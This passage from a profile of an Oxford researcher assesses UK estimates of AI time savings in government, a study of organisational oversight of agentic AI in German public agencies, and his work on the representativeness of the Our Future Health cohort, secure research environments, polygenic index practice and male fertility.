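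The government soon produced much larger estimates. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) put the unrealised benefits of fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year. A minister told Parliament that automating routine tasks accounted for £36 billion of this, according to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. Her department had scaled up an analysis of the civil service to the whole public sector, and she promised to publish a fuller method later. By comparison, Straub and colleagues' 1,200 working years would be worth £60 million at £50,000 a year, a round figure chosen for illustration. The two estimates differ enormously in scope and in how openly their workings were published. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), a review by the data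 governance campaign group Connected by Data, credited the Turing team with a "detailed job" of identifying where AI could be applied, but reported that it could find no published version of an analysis by the government's own digital office.

### Time saved in later trials

In the largest test so far, 20,000 government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook, from September to December 2024 (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the results "spectacular" and equated them to 13 days a year, though he also gave the number of participants as 40,000, twice the actual figure (Kyle, *Peter Kyle's speech at CityWeek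 2025*, 2025).

If all 20,000 participants kept up that saving for a year, it would come to about 1,100 working years, nearly as much as the total Straub and colleagues estimated. The trial doesn't confirm their estimate, however, because participants were summarising emails, updating records and preparing reports, and may have saved little time on the transactions they studied. The 26 minutes also appear to rest on users' own estimates, and usage logs can't show how long a task would have taken without the assistant.

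Evidence from 2026 is closer to front-line work. Probation officers in England and Wales now use Justice Transcribe, a tool that records and writes up their meetings with people under supervision. The Ministry of Justice piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. A National Audit Office case study, reported in Scottish Legal News' *England*, estimates that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year, or about 270 working years. The 2024 count would not have included any of this time because it excluded continuing contact with people already in the system. Officers also reported better records. The estimated time saving is still a projection, as was the claim by the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, in Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) that AI would save the ministry thousands of days of staff time.

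Auditors have been more guarded about the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, one of the topics that scored lowest on the index. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, found "indications of positive impact" on customer service and productivity. Staff at the department use AI to help keep child maintenance payments going and to produce training materials.

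Saving staff time does not by itself save money. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) defines an efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same money. By this definition, a passport officer who saves a minute on each application has not produced an efficiency unless the office processes more applications or spends less. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies in 2025–26, but this total covers efficiencies of every kind, so AI's contribution cannot be determined from it.

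### Agents and the cost of oversight

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) cites the estimate in its opening sentence, among other works, to support the claim that AI, and agents in particular, could transform public bodies. Straub and colleagues did not assess agents, but the argument for using them in government is similar: public-sector tasks are well documented, follow consistent patterns and recur often.

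To study whether public bodies could supervise such systems, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said that separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can veto a project. Project teams consult these units when something changes, such as the type of data used, and oversight largely stops once the units approve. Several interviewees called the relationship between teams and units adversarial, and some trimmed their projects in advance to avoid a dispute.

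Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents make three existing problems worse. An agent acts too often for a separate unit to review each event, so oversight has to be continuous. Useful monitoring requires people who understand both the technology and the work, and agencies have few of them. And because an agent can draw on databases across several departments, it is harder to say who is responsible for what it does. They recommend central coordination, with much of the daily supervision passing to the departments that use the agents. This fits the "team-in-the-loop" argument that Straub helped make two years earlier.

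Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, as the authors acknowledge, and all six officials came from a course that Schmitz coordinated. They described how their agencies oversee digital projects in general, so the conclusions about agents are largely inference. But the officials also said that colleagues with heavy workloads already find overseeing imperfect software a burden, and the 2024 savings estimate leaves out the time spent on oversight. If someone had to spend 30 seconds checking each automated transaction, the assumed saving of one minute would halve, and the total would fall from 1,200 working years to 600.

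## Health data research at Oxford

Straub began his doctorate in population health in 2023 and holds a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, part of a European scheme for training researchers. An earlier profile gave his thesis subject as risky behaviour, but during 2026 the stated subject changed to Our Future Health, the UK's largest health research programme, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science. In the thesis, he examines how well the programme's volunteers represent the population and uses their data to study mental and reproductive health.

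His main empirical paper on the subject appeared in September 2026. The earlier articles in *Nature Genetics*, *Nature Medicine* and *Nature Human Behaviour* are Comments, short pieces in which researchers argue a position and report few or no new findings.

### Who volunteers for Our Future Health

Our Future Health is a charity funded by government, industry and medical charities. It began recruiting in October 2022 and aims to enrol five million people, about a tenth of UK adults. It invites households near its clinics, many of which are in shopping centres and supermarket car parks. Volunteers answer up to 288 questions, attend a clinic for measurements such as blood pressure, give DNA and allow access to their health service records. Our Future Health's *Release 14* (2026), the data it issued that May, covers 2,022,814 people.

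About 4.5% of those invited have agreed to take part. A low response rate can bias results because the people who join often differ from those who don't.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A town has 100,000 adults, of whom 20,000 smoke. Lung disease affects 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. A health study invites every adult, but only 2% of smokers volunteer, compared with 5% of non-smokers.

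| Invented town | Adults | Adults with lung disease | Volunteers | Volunteers with lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Non-smokers | 80,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,600 (3.6%) | 4,400 | 120 (2.7%) |

The researchers would estimate that 2.7% of the town has lung disease, when the true figure is 3.6%. Recruiting twice as many people in the same way would give 2.7% again. The comparison between smokers and non-smokers would still be accurate, because smokers in the sample are still five times as likely to be ill. The researchers could also correct the estimate if they knew how many adults smoke. They would count each smoker 50 times and each non-smoker 20 times, the inverse of their chances of joining, and get 3.6%.

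This correction fails if illness itself keeps people from joining. Suppose only 20 of the 400 smokers who joined were ill, because the sickest did not take part. The weighted estimate would then be 2.6%, and smokers would appear only two and a half times as likely to be ill as non-smokers.

In *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2026) looked for real differences of this kind by comparing the volunteers with the census, the Health Survey for England, national cancer figures and UK Biobank, an older study of about half a million volunteers.

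| Measure | Our Future Health | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 57% | 52% |
| Living in the most deprived fifth of areas | 13% | 20% |
| Living in the least deprived fifth of areas | 27% | 20% |
| Men who smoke | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| Women who smoke | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| Men who drink three or four times a week | 22.9% | 17.1% |
| People with a long-standing illness | 43% | 40% |

The national share of women comes from Our Future Health's comparison with the census. When the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science announced the study, it gave this share as 43%, which is actually the share of men in the cohort.

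Volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier than average, but these volunteers only partly fit that pattern. They smoke less and have less lung cancer at every age with enough cases to compare. The lung cancer gap appears in self-reports, hospital records and the cancer registry, so Straub and colleagues attribute it to a real difference in the cohort rather than poor recording. Yet the volunteers report more depression and anxiety than national surveys find. The researchers suggest that people may now report mental illness more readily, that austerity and the pandemic may have made it more common, and that long waits for treatment may have drawn people with unmet needs into the programme. Rates were similar among earlier and later recruits, but everyone joined after the acute phase of the pandemic, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

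Some differences between the volunteers and the national survey may come from the answer options. About 14% of volunteers rated their health "excellent", while about 36% of people in the survey chose its top category, "very good", which is a weaker claim than "excellent".

Across 109 conditions, the rates that volunteers reported correlated at 0.78 with those in UK Biobank. Straub said that the match with surveys and established cohorts "gives us confidence in the quality of the data". The match is weaker evidence that the volunteers represent the country. The correlation shows that conditions common in one study tend to be common in the other, but it would be just as high if every condition were twice as frequent in one of them. UK Biobank's members are also volunteers, and healthier than average, so both studies' rates could differ from the country's in the same direction.

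The team's test of known risk factors matters more for most medical research. They estimated 18 established links, such as that between smoking and respiratory disease, separately in each cohort, and the strengths of these links also correlated at 0.78. As in the invented town, a sample can give the wrong rate of a disease and still show fairly accurately which factors are associated with it. Straub and colleagues advise against using the cohort to estimate how common diseases are in general.

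They also checked volunteers' reports against hospital records, using a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cancer scored 0.66 and high cholesterol 0.29. The cholesterol score could be low even if people reported accurately, because family doctors usually treat high cholesterol and their records were not yet part of the data.

The cohort's clearest advantage is its size. It includes 172 people with cystic fibrosis, compared with 25 in UK Biobank, and over 40,000 Asian adults aged 18 to 39, more than any other UK cohort. Raghib Ali, the programme's chief executive, called it "much more representative than previous large cohorts". Straub was more guarded, saying that researchers still needed more data on underserved groups. He has declared a role with Our Future Health as a research scholar, and his supervising co-author Melinda Mills, who directs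 the Leverhulme Centre, has declared roles there as an ambassador and ethics adviser. The paper nonetheless describes the cohort's shortfalls in detail.

### Linking volunteers to other data

In October 2025, Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues published the *Nature Genetics* Comment, *Realising the full potential of Our Future Health through data linkage*, which discusses how to correct for these biases and how to combine the cohort with other sources. It draws on earlier research and descriptive charts of the cohort, and does not test the data links it recommends.

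Our Future Health plans to give researchers weights that make its sample of volunteers match the census. Straub and colleagues warn that weights based on characteristics such as age or education may not remove a genetic bias. If some genetic variants make people more likely to volunteer, those variants will still be too common in the weighted data.

Two of the co-authors, Stefania Benonisdottir and Augustine Kong, had already found a way to detect this bias from DNA alone. Siblings share some stretches of DNA and differ in others. When both join a study, a variant in a shared stretch could have influenced both decisions, so variants that encourage participation should be more common in the shared stretches than in the rest. This pattern appeared in UK Biobank. The difference is tiny for any one variant, so the method needs many pairs of relatives. Our Future Health should provide them, since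 it invites whole households.

More distant relatives are useful too. Research in Iceland found that once a tenth of the population had given DNA, nearly everyone had at least one fairly close relative in the data. If a person has 30 such relatives and each has a one-in-ten chance of taking part, the chance that none does is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. By comparing relatives, researchers can work out which parent each copy of a gene came from, and so study variants whose effects depend on whether they came from the mother or the father. In mid-2025 Our Future Health, UK Biobank and Genomics England together held DNA data on about 1.2 million people, only about 2% of UK adults, so much of this benefit depends on Our Future Health reaching its target.

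The Comment also proposes linking volunteers' health records to information about where they live, such as pollution levels. To protect privacy, it would release locations only for areas of 400 to 1,200 households. Tax and education records would be harder to add, because a separate legal framework governs them and volunteers would have to consent. Even health data are hard to match with other studies, because many of the first questionnaire's more than 2,500 response codes have no exact equivalent in the international classifications those studies use.

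Straub and his co-authors' boldest suggestion is that the cohort might partly replace some national surveys, whose response rates are falling. Household responses to the Health Survey for England fell by nearly half between 2019 and 2021. But Our Future Health is an unlikely substitute because its own response rate is 4.5%, and the September 2026 paper's warning about disease rates also counts against the idea. Weighting the cohort's data also requires a trustworthy outside source for comparison. National surveys are among the few sources that could show when the volunteers are unrepresentative, so they become more necessary as the cohort grows.

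### Research inside secure systems

Researchers can analyse Our Future Health data only inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that approved users access remotely. They never download individual records, and they pay for the computing they use. UK Biobank moved to this model in 2024. In a May 2026 *Nature Medicine* Comment, *Enabling discovery in trusted research environments securely with improved tooling*, Straub and Mills accept the need for security but argue that the systems discourage the trial and error that research depends on.

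Analyses can be slow to start, and users may be unable to import their own software. To predict a bill, a researcher has to look up the platform's prices, guess each job's running time and storage needs, and add up the charges by hand. Universities used to absorb many of these costs centrally. Now a doctoral student has to justify them in advance, without knowing what exploring the data will turn up.

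Straub and Mills offer a free software package, Phenofhy, which extracts and checks the cohort's health data. It can also generate artificial data with the same structure, so that researchers can test their code on their own computers before paying for time on the secure system. They recommend that platforms provide cost calculators and data descriptions that people can search without logging in. They also want free computing for peer reviewers and replication teams, who otherwise have to pay to check someone else's work. They expect this problem to grow with AI agents, which reviewers can hardly evaluate without running them on real data.

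Straub and Mills base these complaints on their own experience and, for peer review, on what they call anecdotal evidence. They report no survey of users or measurement of how much time or money Phenofhy saves. Artificial data can expose mistakes in the code, but it won't contain the unexpected errors in real health records that Straub and Mills say exploration is good at finding. Free or cheap computing time therefore probably matters more than the software.

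### Genetics and social outcomes

Straub is also part of a European network that trains researchers in social science genetics, the study of how genetic differences relate to outcomes such as education and income. The field's central tool is the polygenic index, a score for a particular trait. To calculate it, researchers test millions of genetic variants for an association with the trait, give each variant a weight, and add up the weights of the variants a person carries. Companies now sell these scores, including scores for IQ, to people choosing among embryos in fertility treatment.

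Nine early-career researchers responded in May 2026. In *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics*, Straub, Harerimana and colleagues (2026) call for common standards to prevent misuse. Their accepted manuscript, *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics*, sets out the scientific case against reading too much into the scores. In the largest family-based study they cite, the scores accounted for a median of 0.1% of the variation in a range of behavioural traits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03, which is far too weak to predict anything useful about one embryo. Scores for common diseases built from data on people of European ancestry lose more than half their predictive power in people of African ancestry.

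An index also reflects more than biology. The index for educational attainment partly reflects access to schooling, and its relationship with actual attainment has differed between men and women and between generations. Comparing siblings removes some of this confounding, because they share a family background and chance determines which variants each inherits. Straub and colleagues therefore recommend family-based studies where the data allow. They also ask researchers to state whether they are trying to predict an outcome or explain it, and to involve the public in designing sensitive research. People who give DNA for health research may not expect scientists to use it to study income.

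They also propose replacing terms such as "genetic risk" and "predisposition" with "genetic likelihood", which they think sounds less like destiny. They offer no evidence that readers understand it that way, though a simple experiment could test this.

The evidence is stronger for some of the harms they describe than for others. The gunman who killed Black shoppers in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 had cited genetic studies as justification. By contrast, the manuscript acknowledges that there are no well-documented cases of discrimination based on polygenic indices, and its concerns about insurers and employers are forecasts. Most of the recommendations are aimed at academics, but companies sell the embryo tests. Better-written papers might make it harder for those companies to claim scientific support, but only regulation could stop the sales. The manuscript calls for researchers to help draft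 it.

### Men's health and birth rates

Straub's interest in reproductive health centres on men. In *The interplay between male fertility, mental health and sexual function*, Straub and Mills (2024) argue that research on falling birth rates has neglected how men live. Mental health and sexual function affect each other, according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science. Erectile dysfunction can lead to depression or anxiety, which can worsen the dysfunction and reduce the chance of conceiving. Straub and Mills want researchers to study these problems together and governments to include male reproductive health in national strategies. The article is a Comment and does not measure how much these factors contribute to lower birth rates.

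Straub also writes for newspapers, and the BBC and *Men's Health* magazine have featured his research.

In May 2026 Straub published a short illustrated piece, *Declining birth rates are drawing attention to reproductive health and fertility*, on the website of his Oxford college, St Edmund Hall. He responds to a suggestion by the researchers Michael Platt and Peter Sterling that an "epidemic of despair" may explain falling fertility. He maps the number of children per woman in European regions in 2022 beside the suicide rate in 2021. He also compares countries' fertility with the share of people who said they had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks. He writes that the maps tell "a different story".

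Regional averages can show whether places with more suicide or loneliness have fewer births, but not whether despair causes people to have fewer children. Regions differ in housing costs, religion, childcare and the age at which people settle down, and any of these could affect both fertility and mental health. The averages also don't show whether lonely people are the ones who remain childless.

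For the same reasons, the maps cannot disprove Platt and Sterling's hypothesis. If the regions with the most suicide also had the cheapest housing, for example, that could hide a real effect of despair. The hypothesis is also about why fertility has fallen over time, whereas Straub compares places at roughly one moment. Suicide rates cover all ages, including people too old to have children. A better test would follow the same adults for years and record their mental health before they decide whether to have children. Our Future Health could eventually support such a test, since it plans to send its volunteers repeated questionnaires.
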